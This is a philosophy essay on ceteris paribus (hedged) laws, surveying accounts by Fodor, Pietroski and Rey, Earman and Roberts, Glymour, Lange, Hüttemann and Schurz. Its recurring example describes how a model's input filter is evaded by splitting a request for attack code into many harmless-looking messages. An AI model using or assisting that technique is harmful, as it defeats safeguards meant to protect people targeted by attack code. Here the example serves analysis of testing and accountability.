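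According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the law also comes out true on Fodor's account. A kangaroo standing to her right is a completer, since she will see it if she looks to the right and not otherwise. Looking to the right does make a difference when a kangaroo is there, so the example doesn't quite belong with laws in which A has no bearing on B, where the encyclopedia puts it. The law is useless because there is almost never a kangaroo there, and because the law can't be used to predict when there will be one. The spheres and the kangaroo therefore show different weaknesses in the proposal, and a requirement that A be relevant to B would deal more easily with the spheres.

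Woodward's example of charged particles is a problem for Pietroski and Rey's account, as it was for Fodor's. If a particle does not accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, or at any other rate we choose, the strength of the field around it explains why, and the field also explains how other particles nearby move.

### Too weak and too strong

The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the account is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it establishes no relevant connection between A and B, as the spheres example shows. It is too strong because it presupposes determinism, and in areas of science that involve chance, some exceptions have no cause that guarantees them.

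For example, suppose a kind of radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, so on average half of any sample decays in each minute. Ceteris paribus, such an atom decays within ten minutes. About one atom in a thousand does not, and on the usual understanding of quantum physics nothing distinguishes it beforehand from the other 999. Its survival has no explanation of the required kind, let alone an independent one. The generalisation therefore fails the test that the statement about spheres passes, even though a technician can rely on it to decide when a sample is safe to handle.

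Pietroski and Rey could answer that they offered only a sufficient condition, so the generalisation about atoms may be acceptable for some other reason. That answer is consistent with their formal conditions, but it is harder to reconcile with their comparison to a cheque, because they wrote that a cheque was no good to begin with if the promise behind it cannot be kept. Nobody can keep that promise for the surviving atoms. They could relax the notion of explanation so that a factor could explain an exception merely by making it more likely, but then more exceptions would count as explained, and laws like the one about the kangaroo would pass even more easily.

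Some exceptions have a physical explanation but do not come from interference. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, takes his main example from the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that an ice cube in hot water will melt if the two are isolated. But the laws that govern the molecules allow a few extraordinarily unlikely starting arrangements from which, without any outside interference, the ice cube would grow and the water would get hotter. He calls generalisations with such exceptions *minutis rectis* laws, meaning that they hold when the details are right.

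It is unclear what Pietroski and Rey should say about an ice cube that did grow in this way. The arrangement of the molecules explains the growth, but that arrangement is the form that "an ice cube in hot water" took on that occasion. In Fodor's terms it is a realizer of A, and not obviously a fact distinct from A. If it is not a separate fact, the exception has no independent explanation and the second law fails the test. If it is, the law's hedge has to cover arrangements of this kind. Fenton-Glynn warns that a law on which a system's entropy does not decrease "except when its initial microstate is such that it does decrease" comes close to being empty.

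His other main example is less of a problem for them. Ecologists use an equation on which a population will grow if it is well below the number its habitat can support. A cull that prevented this growth would be an ordinary case of interference. But the population may also shrink because of exactly where each animal was at the start, since this affects which animals compete for food and which can find mates. An ecologist could often confirm such an explanation independently, for example by finding that the animals had stripped some patches of vegetation and left others untouched. So an exception that arises inside the system may still meet Pietroski and Rey's standard, provided the details that explain it leave other traces that someone could find.

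### What the promise is still worth

Defenders of the proposal can appeal to interference. *Other Things Being Equal* argues that hedged laws have substantive consequences because their apparent exceptions must be explicable by "real interfering factors", which people ignore when they state the law. Given this wording, one could object to the statement about spheres on the grounds that the electrons in a glass marble do not interfere with anything. Being round gives the marble no tendency to conduct that they could block.

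The objection is correct, but we can make it only because we already know that shape doesn't affect conduction. Earman and Roberts foresaw a difficulty of this sort. They saw no way to add a relevance requirement to the conditions without relying on a prior understanding of hedged laws, though later writers, including Strevens, have tried to find one.

Even without a repair, the proposal makes people answer for particular exceptions, which Fodor's does not. Lange's runner, who boasts of a four-minute mile and then blames the track, would have to show that the track explains something else, such as slow times by other runners. If she blames sunny Tuesdays in March, she will find it harder to name anything else they explain. An oncologist who says that smoking causes cancer, ceteris paribus, can no longer dismiss a healthy smoker by saying that something must have interfered. She has to expect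 that there is some protective factor, perhaps genetic, that would show up in other ways.

A hedged law is still difficult to refute under these rules. If researchers search for an independent explanation without finding one, there may be none, or they may have looked in the wrong place. This matters less if we treat the proposal as a rule about when to accept a law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia does when it says that an exception calls for independent evidence of a disturbing factor. The people who assert the law then have to produce that evidence, and the law is less credible until they do.

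The developer who says its model does not give working attack code when used as intended would also need an independent explanation for each exception. Suppose a customer gets attack code and the developer blames misuse. If the records show that the customer split one request into forty harmless-looking pieces, the splitting explains the attack code, and also why the conversation ran to forty messages and why the input filter flagged none of them. If the developer can point only to the attack code itself, it has no independent explanation, and its customers have no reason to accept the excuse.

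But the developer could keep its promise every time even if the model gave attack code every day. Something about a request will usually explain both why it succeeded and other features of the model's answer. The same explanations would work equally well if the developer had claimed that the model does not give attack code when its window has a dark background. Pietroski and Rey ask for an explanation only after an exception has occurred, whereas a customer deciding whether to install the model needs to know in advance which uses are safe.

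## Earman, Roberts and Smith: replace the hedge with a definite claim

In 1999 Earman and Roberts examined Fodor's account of the hedge, Pietroski and Rey's and five others, and concluded that philosophers had set themselves the wrong task in trying to analyse it more carefully. If economists cannot say when the law of demand holds, they should try to find out, and they won't find out from a theory of the words "ceteris paribus". Earman and Roberts wrote that the sciences need "not finer logic chopping but better science". Three years later, they and Sheldon Smith went further, denying that there are any ceteris paribus laws, in physics or elsewhere, and arguing that adding a hedge to a testable claim makes it untestable.

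They did not object to a hedge that abbreviates a known list of conditions. They also thought that philosophers attach hedges to laws that don't need them. According to Coulomb's law, two oppositely charged particles attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance between them. Other forces may still drive the particles apart, but this is not an exception, because the law concerns only the electrical force. Boyle's law, by contrast, is false, because it treats gas molecules as if they had no volume. For some gases, at some pressures and temperatures, the error is too small to matter, and "other things being equal" adds nothing to that explanation. The remaining hedges are those of economists and psychologists who know that a generalisation has exceptions but cannot list them all. Earman and Roberts say that such a hedge stands for "we-know-not-what".

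### Why a hedge makes a claim untestable

Suppose an economist asserts the law of demand without a hedge. She learns that demand for umbrellas has risen while supply has not changed, and she predicts a higher price. Her prediction also depends on auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumption that the sales figures are accurate. If the price stays the same, either the law or one of these assumptions is false, and she can check the assumptions.

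Now she adds "ceteris paribus". The same information no longer implies that the price will rise, because something may interfere. It doesn't give the rise a definite probability either, because the hedge gives her no way to estimate how often things interfere. Her claim is therefore not refuted if the price stays the same, and not supported if the price rises, since it gave her no reason to expect a rise.

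She could restore the prediction by assuming that nothing is interfering with the umbrella market. Earman and colleagues answer with a dilemma. If she can state this assumption in a form that people can check, for instance that there are no price controls and that sellers know about the extra demand, she should put these conditions into her claim and drop the hedge. If she can't, her prediction depends on an assumption that nobody can test, and she can blame that assumption whenever the prediction fails. An honest test may rely on auxiliary hypotheses only if people can test those too, at least in principle.

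They considered this objection decisive. They put less weight on the more familiar complaint that nobody can say what would make a hedged law true, because people may understand a concept without being able to define it.

Defenders of hedged laws often point to evidence that seems to confirm them. If F and G are strongly correlated in some large population, that is evidence for a precise claim about the correlation. If researchers can also explain why many Fs are not Gs, that is evidence for those explanations. Earman and colleagues ask what anyone would gain by adding that Fs are Gs, ceteris paribus, since the addition yields no new predictions.

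We also don't need a ceteris paribus law to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. If the water in a certain cup had come from the Atlantic, it would have been salty. We can support this by pointing out that almost all samples of Atlantic water are salty, that almost all the exceptions have been purified, and that the water in the cup has not been.

This part of their case is harder to answer than the dilemma. Suppose the developer publishes its logs, which show that with the filter on, 3 requests in 100,000 produced working attack code, all three from people who had split up their requests. A customer who has read this would seem to learn nothing more from also being told that the model does not give attack code when used as intended.

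The dilemma assumes that people must state a condition in a checkable form before they can test it, but people often recognise things they can't define. Earman and colleagues concede in a note that Lange's claim about the British navy seems perfectly meaningful, although it ends with "or something like that". A historian can see that the exceptions don't cover the baker's son, and can therefore test the claim against him. Earman and colleagues suspect that their reply to Pietroski and Rey would apply here too, but admit that showing this would take more work. Their argument is therefore strongest against hedges whose exceptions nobody can recognise in advance.

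### What a hedge would have to mean

Before giving up on hedged laws, Earman and Roberts tried to construct the best account of them that they could. Take a generalisation that belongs to some science, such as psychology or economics. The hedged version of it is true for that science if

- (i) there is no condition that the science can both describe and bring about under which the generalisation is not even approximately true,
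- (ii) there is some condition under which the generalisation is true or approximately true, and
- (iii) the condition in (ii) holds in most of the generalisation's intended applications.

Clauses (i) and (ii) define a weak sense of "ceteris paribus", and all three clauses define a strong sense. To count as a law, the hedged claim must also have whatever distinguishes strict laws from accidental truths.

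Clause (i) comes from Mott, who held that a generalisation is not a law in any interesting sense if people can systematically produce exceptions to it. Under this clause, a security tester who can get attack code whenever she likes by splitting her requests refutes the developer's hedged claim, even if ordinary customers never split theirs. Her successes would not refute it under Pietroski and Rey's conditions, because the splitting independently explains each of them. The developer could still limit the claim to requests that nobody has split, but it would have to state that new condition openly.

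The clause also makes the truth of a hedged claim depend on what a science can do. If economists began to use the vocabulary and techniques of microphysics, they might discover physical states that defeat the law of demand. It would then stop being a law of economics, even though markets had not changed. Earman and Roberts accepted this consequence.

A claim can be true in the weak sense and still be useless for prediction. Suppose psychologists hold that children work harder after a teacher praises them, but this is true only of the one child in twenty who has a certain brain chemistry. Psychologists can neither describe nor alter this chemistry, so they cannot say in their own terms which children are the exceptions. The generalisation does hold under some condition, so it seems to satisfy both clauses, but anyone who relies on it will be wrong about nineteen children in twenty.

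Even if half of all children had the right chemistry, the psychologists would not know which half. To find out, they would need a theory of the brain that lies outside their subject. Earman and Roberts say the hedge then has only a "wannabe" sense. Using it amounts to admitting that the science has no reliable generalisation yet, perhaps while hoping that there is one close to the one stated.

Clause (iii) removes this problem by requiring the right condition to hold in "most of the intended applications". A severe brain haemorrhage may stop someone from pursuing what she wants, but psychologists don't intend their generalisations to cover people who are having one. However, the clause has a definite meaning only if the quoted phrase does.

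### Thermodynamics and near-laws

Physicists can supply one for the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of a closed system never decreases. The law has exceptions, as Fenton-Glynn's growing ice cube illustrated. Small ones are visible through a low-power microscope in Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. People once worried that a device could collect these fluctuations and run an engine on only the heat of its surroundings. Such a device would produce exceptions on demand, and the law would fail clause (i). A long history of failed attempts and some theoretical arguments strongly suggest that nobody can build one.

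For the other two clauses, Earman and Roberts turn to statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motions of molecules. This theory includes a measure of how large a share of all possible molecular arrangements has a given property. The arrangements that would make a system violate the second law permanently are thought to have measure zero. They are possible only in the sense that a dart could hit one particular mathematical point on a board. Temporary violations large enough to notice without a microscope are extremely unlikely. "Most" therefore has an exact meaning here, and the law easily satisfies the clause.

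They call a non-strict generalisation like this a near-law. It is true or approximately true in almost all of its intended applications, in a sense that scientists can make precise. People can test it, explain things with it, and use it to work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

Yet physicists do not generally put a ceteris paribus clause in front of the second law. When they discovered exceptions to it, they described the law as approximate and used statistical mechanics to explain its limits. Psychologists and economists do use such clauses, but nobody can say exactly what "most of the intended applications" means for their generalisations. Earman and Roberts concluded that a hedge is a sign that scientists are still developing a theory and have not yet found a near-law. They compare hedged laws to Michael Faraday's descriptions of lines of force, which helped physicists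 find the laws of electrodynamics but were not laws themselves. Philosophers would gain little by working out exactly what would make Faraday's statements true.

The demand for a perfectly definite sense is too strict. The word "most", like Silverberg's "sufficiently many", is vague but has clear cases, so people can find out that a claim using it is wrong.

Earman and Roberts also expected that scientists would usually need a more basic theory before they could define "most", as they needed statistical mechanics for thermodynamics. But the developer could define its intended applications as all the requests that customers sent in March, and count, without knowing anything about how the model works inside. The count would not explain why April should be similar, and a more basic theory would help with that.

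### A statistical claim in place of a law

Anyone who holds that the other sciences have no strict laws and that hedged laws are empty must still meet Pietroski and Rey's challenge to say how those sciences explain anything. Earman and Roberts answered with an example from Harold Kincaid, a philosopher who defended hedged laws and had listed nine methods by which social scientists confirm them. Kincaid's model of good practice was *Agrarian Revolutions* (1975), J. Paige's study of political activity among people who work the land.

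On their reading, Paige's methods tested a claim of this form:

In population H, P is positively correlated with S across all sub-populations that are homogeneous with respect to the variables V₁, …, Vₙ.

H is the human population between 1948 and 1970, P is the degree of political activity among cultivators, and S describes their economic relations with non-cultivators. The variables V₁ to Vₙ are other factors that might affect the result, such as whether there is a progressive urban party nearby. To control for that factor, we could sort farming regions by whether they have such a party nearby, then look for the correlation within each group. If the parties alone were responsible for the correlation, it would disappear within the groups.

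The hedged version of this claim is "Ceteris paribus, P and S covary." The hedge covers the variables that Paige controlled for and any other interfering factors, including those that nobody has thought of. If the correlation disappears when a researcher sorts the regions, the statistical claim is false, but the researcher can still defend the hedged claim, because some unlisted factor may have interfered. Earman and Roberts thought that there was no further claim to infer from the statistical one, not merely that inferring it would be rash. They had no objection to using the hedged sentence as shorthand for the statistical one.

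Paige's results can still help explain particular events. Cartwright knew what had killed her camellias without knowing any law about camellias in hot soil, and a historian may similarly be able to explain why the cultivators in one district became politically active. The statistics also show which features of a community make such activity more likely.

Earman and colleagues offer a similar defense of the oncologist who says that smoking causes cancer. If asked why she doesn't say that smoking prevents cancer, she can reply that lung cancer is more common among smokers, and that certain compounds in tobacco smoke make normal cells turn cancerous at a higher rate in the laboratory. They suggest that her hedged sentence is a short, imprecise way of conveying these precise, testable claims. Alternatively, they suggest, she is asserting that such evidence exists and showing that she is committed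 to explaining cancer by smoking. On this second reading, she could withdraw the sentence but keep the data if, for example, some common cause turned out to lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer.

Glymour (2002), in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, rejects this proposal. He imagines a Russian scientist who knows only Russian data and an oncologist who knows only other data. Both say that smoking causes cancer, and the Russian concludes that they agree. Earman, Roberts and Smith would have to say that they don't. Glymour exaggerates when he writes that causal claims have no content on this view, since the oncologist does assert that there is evidence. But his example shows that the proposal misidentifies what she asserts. The two scientists agree about what smoking does to people, and neither is making a claim about the other's data.

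### Does the hedge come back?

It is also open to question whether statistical claims can serve as laws. Hüttemann and Reutlinger (2013), in *Against the Statistical Account of Special Science Laws*, objected to expressing the content of special science laws in statistical terms. Reutlinger (2014), in *Do Statistical Laws Solve the ‘Problem of Provisos’?*, argued that the statistical account does not remove the hedges that scientists cannot spell out. He added that some laws describe idealised systems and are hard to read as purely statistical.

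A hedge might return when someone applies the statistical claim outside the population it names. Suppose a government in 2026 wants to use Paige's correlation to predict unrest in its own countryside. The claim covers the years from 1948 to 1970, so the government must assume that nothing important has changed since, and it cannot list everything that might have. This is not quite a fair criticism of the statistical claim itself, which is definite because it is limited to a named population. But people usually want laws for cases that nobody has studied.

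Earman and colleagues allow that evidence from one population may support a claim about a broader class of populations. That claim would also be definite, and it could be false. The government could therefore name the class and accept the risk of being wrong. That seems better than a hedge, although the government's reasons for choosing one class over another may be no easier to spell out than the hedge was.

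Reutlinger's point about idealisation is harder to answer with statistics. Nobody can collect a sample of gases whose molecules have no volume, so a law about such gases does not describe a correlation in any population. Earman and Roberts treat Boyle's law separately, as false but close enough to the truth for many purposes. If they are right, the sciences rely on useful approximations as well as statistical claims, and the statistical account covers only part of what the sciences do.

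### Settling a hedged claim in the long run

Glymour also replied to the charge that nobody can test hedged claims. He took it to mean that no finite series of observations could decisively verify or refute them. But no finite series can verify an unhedged universal claim either, since the next case may always be an exception. For universal claims, he argued, the most we can require of a method is that it makes a finite number of mistakes and then always gives the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has made its last mistake.

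He showed how a hedged claim could meet this standard. Let X be the outcome that someone says will normally occur. Before each new case, she states the condition she currently counts as normal, which she may revise as she learns. Her claim that normally X produces a series of definite conjectures: "if A₁ then X", "if A₂ then X", and so on. She may also give up on X and conjecture "if Aₙ then not X". The data verify the hedged claim in the limit if only finitely many of her conjectures are wrong or predict that X will not occur.

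The developer could begin with "if the filter is on, the model gives no working attack code". If someone then gets working attack code by splitting a request across messages, the developer could revise the claim to "if the filter is on and the whole request arrives in one message, the model gives no working attack code". If the exceptions eventually stop, the hedged claim has passed.

Glymour admits that a person could make the claim trivial by choosing ever stronger conditions. If the stated condition never holds, "if Aₙ then X" is never wrong, but nobody learns anything from it. He replies that scientists don't have to do this and can detect colleagues who do, though he does not say how. One could at least record how often the stated condition holds. If a developer's conditions covered 90 per cent of requests last year and cover 5 per cent now, the developer has been protecting its claim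 by leaving most of its customers' requests uncovered.

Sometimes it is better to respond to an exception with a new claim. Glymour mentions the discovery that mouse kidney cells express their genes quite differently aboard the Space Shuttle than on the ground. Biologists can say that the cells normally behave one way on Earth and normally behave another way in microgravity, instead of adding "and not in orbit" to an old hedge.

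Glymour's account succeeds against the charge as he understood it, because the inquirer commits herself before each case. But the claim tested in each case is always a definite one, such as "if the filter is on and the request arrives in one message". Earman, Roberts and Smith could accept this and say that the hedge itself added nothing. Verification in the limit is also little use to a customer who must decide today whether to install the model, since there may be more exceptions to come. A public record of the developer's past conjectures and failures would help her more. Glymour himself was more confident that his opponents were wrong than that he had found the right alternative.

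### Letting a regression model fill in the hedge

In *Ceteris Paribus-Laws: A Naturalistic Account*, Kowalenko proposed to find the missing conditions in the statistical models that scientists already use. His main example is the effect of smoking during pregnancy on a baby's lungs. Researchers divide the time a newborn takes to reach its fastest airflow when breathing out by the total time of that breath out. A lower ratio generally indicates weaker lungs.

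Mothers who smoke may also differ from other mothers in income, health and much else, and it would be unethical to assign pregnant women to smoke at random. Researchers therefore use multivariate regression, which fits an equation such as

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ + e

to the data. Here Y is the baby's ratio, X₁ might be the number of cigarettes its mother smokes each day, and the other Xs are factors such as birth weight. The term e stands for whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The number β₁ is the change in Y that goes with one more cigarette a day while the other variables in the equation keep their values. Economics textbooks call this the "ceteris paribus" interpretation of the number.

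Kowalenko discusses three studies. In Australia, Stick and Burton began with thirteen factors and found that five predicted a lower ratio: the baby's age and breathing rate, a family history of asthma, high blood pressure in the mother, and her smoking. The average ratio was 0.049 lower when mothers smoked more than ten cigarettes a day than when they did not smoke. In Norway, Lødrup and colleagues found a difference of 0.04 for the same amount of active or passive smoking. They controlled for birth weight, family income and parents' allergies, among other things, and estimated a fall of 0.0021 for each daily cigarette. In Britain, Hoo and colleagues found a difference of 0.057 between premature babies whose mothers smoked at all and those whose mothers did not.

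On this account, the hedge in "ceteris paribus, smoking more than ten cigarettes a day during pregnancy lowers the ratio by 0.049" refers to the factors that Stick and Burton controlled for. Fodor would call these factors a completer, but here the researchers' model determines what they are. The claim is testable because others can compare smokers and non-smokers who are alike in these factors. The account also rules out Woodward's joke laws. To defend the claim that all human beings speak French, ceteris paribus, a researcher would need independent evidence for the factors that supposedly stop most people from speaking it, and a serious model of the data would not include such factors.

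One of the paper's reviewers objected that this hedge is merely the kind of abbreviation that Earman, Roberts and Smith never disputed. Kowalenko replies that scientists do not separate conditions nobody knows yet from conditions nobody could ever know, because nobody can say what perfect knowledge would include. This may be true, but it does not answer the objection. Kowalenko's hedge has content because a list can replace it, which is what Earman, Roberts and Smith asked for.

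He adds to their position the claim that a hedged law also implies that the factors left off its list make no difference, as far as the evidence shows. A statistical claim about one group of Australian babies doesn't imply this. If a later study found that air pollution changes the effect of smoking, researchers would have to correct the law by adding air pollution to the list.

The harder problem is combining the lists. The US Surgeon General's report of 2004 drew on all three studies to conclude that smoking during pregnancy reduces babies' lung function, and that conclusion has no single list of controls. Merging the lists would produce an enormous set of conditions, and Kowalenko expects that some would contradict one another, for example if one study covered only premature babies and another only babies born at term. He has no satisfactory solution, and he notes that Glymour's two oncologists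 raise much the same difficulty. Yet a doctor who advises a pregnant woman to stop smoking relies on the general conclusion without needing to know which variables the Norwegians controlled for.

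## Lange, Cartwright, Schurz and Spohn: practice, capacities and normal conditions

A doctor who advises a pregnant woman to stop smoking could not list every condition on which the advice depends, but other doctors would mostly agree about which patients it applies to. Marc Lange thinks this kind of agreement, learned in training and largely unwritten, can give an indefinite hedge a definite meaning. Nancy Cartwright and Andreas Hüttemann hold instead that a hedged law describes a capacity, which a thing keeps even when something stops the capacity from showing. Gerhard Schurz and Wolfgang Spohn think such a law describes what normally happens.

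### Learning what counts as interference

Lange started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to count in twos, does so correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is going on in the same way. His teacher can give him a second rule for applying the first, but he may misunderstand that one too. Lange concluded that no rule, including a statement of a law, states everything a person must know to apply it. People must already know how to use the phrase "in the absence of disturbing factors", just as they must know how to use every other phrase in a law.

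This explains why physicists don't mention hammers when they predict how much a heated bar will expand. Anyone likely to question the prediction already believes that nobody is hammering the bar. But people must be able to teach this shared understanding and discuss it openly when they disagree, and researchers must agree on which predictions follow from the law.

Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, discussed the law of definite proportions, according to which a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms randomly replace some of its aluminium atoms, so one ruby may have five times as much chromium per gram of oxygen as another. Polyoxyethylene is an exception because its molecules are chains of varying length, and the two ends make up a smaller share of the mass in a longer chain. So the law holds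 unless the compound is like ruby, or like polyoxyethylene, or something like that. A chemist who knows why these two are exceptions can argue that olivine is like ruby, since magnesium and iron atoms replace each other in it, and that nylon is like polyoxyethylene.

In this case the looser wording covers the exceptions better than the more precise "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer", which leaves out DNA. DNA also has variable proportions, but it comes in separate molecules, so it is not a network solid, and its units are not all identical, so strictly speaking it is not a polymer. Chemists can still see that DNA varies for the same reasons as the listed exceptions: some of its parts can replace others, and its molecules differ in length.

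The example of the runner who boasts of a four-minute mile shows what happens without such an understanding. In the 2002 version, Jones says that he can run a four-minute mile except on a muddy track, or when he has hurt his leg, or something like that. He then fails on a dry track with two healthy legs. His listeners might have accepted a fever as an excuse, because a fever weakens a runner much as an injury does. Instead he blames the race being on the third Sunday in March. The date is nothing like mud or a bad leg, so his hedge no longer has a definite meaning. Lange had earlier made the same complaint about fortune tellers who explain each failed prediction by citing a condition they neglected to mention.

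Pietroski and Rey would ask Jones what else the date explains. Lange would ask how the date resembles the exceptions Jones has already given. People can often answer Lange's question before the race.

### Exceptions that scientists may ignore

Even an expert does not know everything that could upset a law. The scientists who discovered Boyle's law did not yet have the theory that explains a gas's behaviour by the motion of its molecules, so they could not have known that the size of the molecules, or their tendency to stick to the walls of the container, causes small departures from the law. Lange argued that they did not need to know, because the hedge has to cover only factors that arise often enough, and have large enough effects, to make predictions too unreliable for the purposes at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a comet that destroys all life on Earth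 just after the supply of some product increases. The price would not fall as economists predict, but they can leave comets out of their hedge because such collisions hardly ever happen.

If a blow too light to matter shortens the heated bar very slightly, nothing counts as interfering, yet the bar does not expand by exactly the predicted amount. Lange accepted the odd consequence that the hedged law is false as a description of how bars behave. In his 1993 paper, he proposed that a law is instead a norm about which predictions people ought to accept. A builder may be right to use the equation for a bar that someone is tapping, while the maker of a precision instrument would be wrong to do so.

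His other limit comes from what a science is for. Ecologists who study life on islands have proposed the area law,

S = cA^z,

where S is the number of species of some group on an island, A is the island's area, and c and z are positive constants for that group and that set of islands. If z is 0.3, an island ten times as large has about twice as many species. Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson explained this by noting that a larger island supports larger populations, which are less likely to die out by chance, and is easier for stray animals to reach. The hedge covers factors such as distance from the mainland and variety of habitat, since a small island near the coast may have more species than a large one far out at sea.

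Without the Earth's magnetic field, cosmic rays might have prevented life from arising, and islands of every size would have no species. Lange thought the area law does not need a condition excluding this case, because ecologists do not study what would have happened on a different sort of planet. They do want to know how many species Montserrat would have if it were half as large, so the law must hold in that case. He called a set of claims stable for a science if they remain reliable under every supposition that is consistent with them and interests its researchers. On his account, this stability makes them laws of that science.

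A law of ecology might even survive a change in the laws of physics. If some birds had organs that slightly weakened gravity and helped them take off, large islands would still be easier to reach than small ones. Lange inferred that an ecologist's explanation can have a kind of independence from physics. He left open whether island ecology has any laws, because currents, storms, predators and the shape of the island may matter so much that ecologists have to study each case separately.

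Earman and Roberts objected that if nobody states in advance what a hedged law excludes, scientists could, in words Lange quotes, "capriciously and tacitly change" what counts as interference to protect the law from new data. Lange replied that an explicit list doesn't guarantee against this either. Chemists who had written "unless it is a network solid or a polymer" might, on discovering DNA, all declare that it had always been a polymer in their sense. A critic could show they were wrong by pointing out that all their standard examples of polymers have many identical units. A critic can give the same kind of reason against stretching an unwritten hedge.

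Lange is right that no wording makes people honest, but it is easier to catch someone changing a written list, because an outsider can compare the old version with the new one. His account also gives a hedge content mainly for people who share the practice. A developer's engineers might all agree on which uses of their model are intended, while a customer who has never worked with them could not tell whether her own use is one of the intended ones.

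### Capacities that remain when hidden

John Stuart Mill denied in 1836 that laws have exceptions. He took the law about falling bodies to be that heavy bodies tend to fall. A rising balloon fits this law because it also tends to fall, though the surrounding air overcomes that tendency. In his view, two laws are at work, and both apply in every case.

Cartwright developed the idea of capacities to explain why scientists care about ideal conditions that almost never occur. They study a factor by itself to learn what it will do when other factors are present. She says this makes sense only if the factor "has a fixed capacity that it carries with it from situation to situation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia).

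In Hüttemann's *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics* (2014), the capacities are dispositions, properties that a thing can have without showing them. A glass is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf. Hüttemann replaces "ceteris paribus, all As behave in way B" with "all As are disposed to behave in way B". The new claim is strict without a ceteris paribus clause, because an A has the disposition even when something interferes with its behavior. Lange's dilemma therefore does not seem to arise.

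Earman and Roberts asked how a tendency could explain what actually happens, when for all we know other tendencies may be stronger. Hüttemann answers that physicists have laws of composition, which determine what happens when several tendencies act together. A molecule of carbon monoxide, for example, both rotates and vibrates. Physicists first write down an expression for the energy of something that only rotates, then one for something that only vibrates:

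- H_rot = L²/2I, where L is angular momentum and I is the moment of inertia.
- H_osc = P²/2μ + μω²Q²/2, where P is momentum, Q is position, μ is the reduced mass and ω is the frequency.

In this simple case, the quantum-mechanical law for combining systems allows physicists to add the two expressions. The sum gives the energies that the whole molecule can have, which are the only ones anyone can measure. Neither tendency ever shows by itself in the molecule, but physicists can calculate what each contributes. When the parts affect one another, as the ions in a crystal do, physicists also need laws of interaction, which add further terms.

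Lange agreed that a law about a single influence, such as Coulomb's, needs no hedge against other influences, unlike Boyle's law, which concerns the net result of everything that affects the gas. Earman, Roberts and Smith put the law of thermal expansion in the same class as Coulomb's, and Lange admitted that, if they are right, his example of the heated bar does not illustrate his point.

He was less sure that the separate forces are real. One reason to think an electric field is real is that it contains energy proportional to the square of its strength. If two fields of strengths 3 and 4 point the same way, the total strength is 7 and the energy is proportional to 49, but the energies of the two separate fields would add up to only 9 + 16 = 25. The argument therefore supports the reality of the total field and not of its parts. This need not count against Hüttemann's account, because he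 tries to do without separate effects that come between a disposition and the behaviour of the whole.

### When does a capacity show?

Lipton (1999) says in *All Else Being Equal* that most laws are ceteris paribus laws. He was sympathetic to dispositions, but he raised what has become the main objection to using them to replace hedged laws. Someone who ascribes a disposition must say when it will show. If a heavy body is disposed to fall when nothing interferes, and "interferes" means "stops it from falling", then the claim is as empty as the hedged law it replaced.

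Hüttemann replies that the disposition shows when the system is isolated, with no other factors present. Since harmless factors must be absent too, nobody has to decide which factors count as interfering. The condition is precise, but no real system meets it, so a claim about isolated bodies might be empty in another way. Hüttemann relies on the laws of composition to prevent this, since they connect what a thing would do alone with what it does when other factors are present.

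They also help physicists test such claims. According to Newton's first law, a body stays at rest or moves in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on it. Physicists can test this law even though nobody can observe a body free of all forces, and even though it looks as if one could defend the law forever by inventing forces. Hüttemann compares it with a made-up rival, that every body rotates unless a force acts on it. When physicists send a charged particle through a magnetic field and make the field weaker and weaker, the path becomes straighter, as Newton's law predicts, and the particle gets no closer to the behaviour that the rival predicts.

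Hüttemann also allows physicists to do this on paper, by calculating how a comet would move if the sun had less and less mass. That calculation is weaker evidence because it uses Newton's second law, which already implies that a body with no force on it does not accelerate. The experiment with the magnetic field, by contrast, could have turned out differently.

He keeps Pietroski and Rey's requirement that every exception have an independent explanation, and also requires evidence that A would be enough for B if the disturbing factors were absent. This added test rules out all but one of Woodward's supposed laws that charged particles accelerate, ceteris paribus, at rate n, where n can be any number. As physicists reduce the outside fields, the acceleration approaches zero, so only the law for n = 0 passes. If the field is part of the system, again only one rate is correct. The test also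 seems to exclude the law that spherical bodies conduct electricity. The molecular structure that stops a glass marble from conducting is part of the marble, so isolating the marble would not make it conduct.

The account works best in fundamental physics, where scientists have exact laws of composition. Hüttemann doubts that chemistry or biology has them, though he thinks rougher local rules would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a further difficulty for the view that every law describes a disposition. On that view, a law of composition describes one too, so we would need another law for cases in which that disposition did not show.

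Suppose the developer claims that its model has a disposition to refuse requests for attack code. To use this claim, a customer would have to know how the disposition combines with her instructions to the model, the documents she gives it and the length of the conversation. Nobody has a law of composition for these factors. The disposition can't be observed in isolation either, because the model can refuse only when it receives a request. The developer could still measure how particular instructions change the rate of refusal, and might find a rule that holds for some of them.

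### What normally happens

On an account where a hedge only excludes interference, a hedged claim can be true however common interference is. Take the claim that, ceteris paribus, no tyre blows out. If every burst tyre has a cause, such as a nail or too heavy a load, then a tyre free of all such causes does not burst, and the claim is true. It would remain true on a road so full of nails that nine tyres in ten burst. Philosophers who explain hedges by normality also require that the situation without interference be the usual one, so the claim that tyres normally stay intact is false on that road.

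The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the tyre claim among those that fail this requirement, along with the claim that, ceteris paribus, there are no clouds in the sky. Whether the tyre claim fails depends on what we count, since very few tyres burst on any one journey. The cloud claim fails more clearly because, although every cloud has a cause, a cloudy sky is at least as common as a clear one in many places.

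Schurz analyses hedged laws outside physics as normic laws, which have the form "As are normally Bs". His examples include the laws that birds can normally fly and that turning the ignition key normally starts the car. In *Normic Laws and the Significance of Nonmonotonic Reasoning for Philosophy of Science*, he answers the charge that such laws are empty by arguing that they have a statistical consequence, namely that most As are Bs. "Most" gives no exact figure, but people can still test the law by counting cases, and the law about seeing a kangaroo on the right fails at once.

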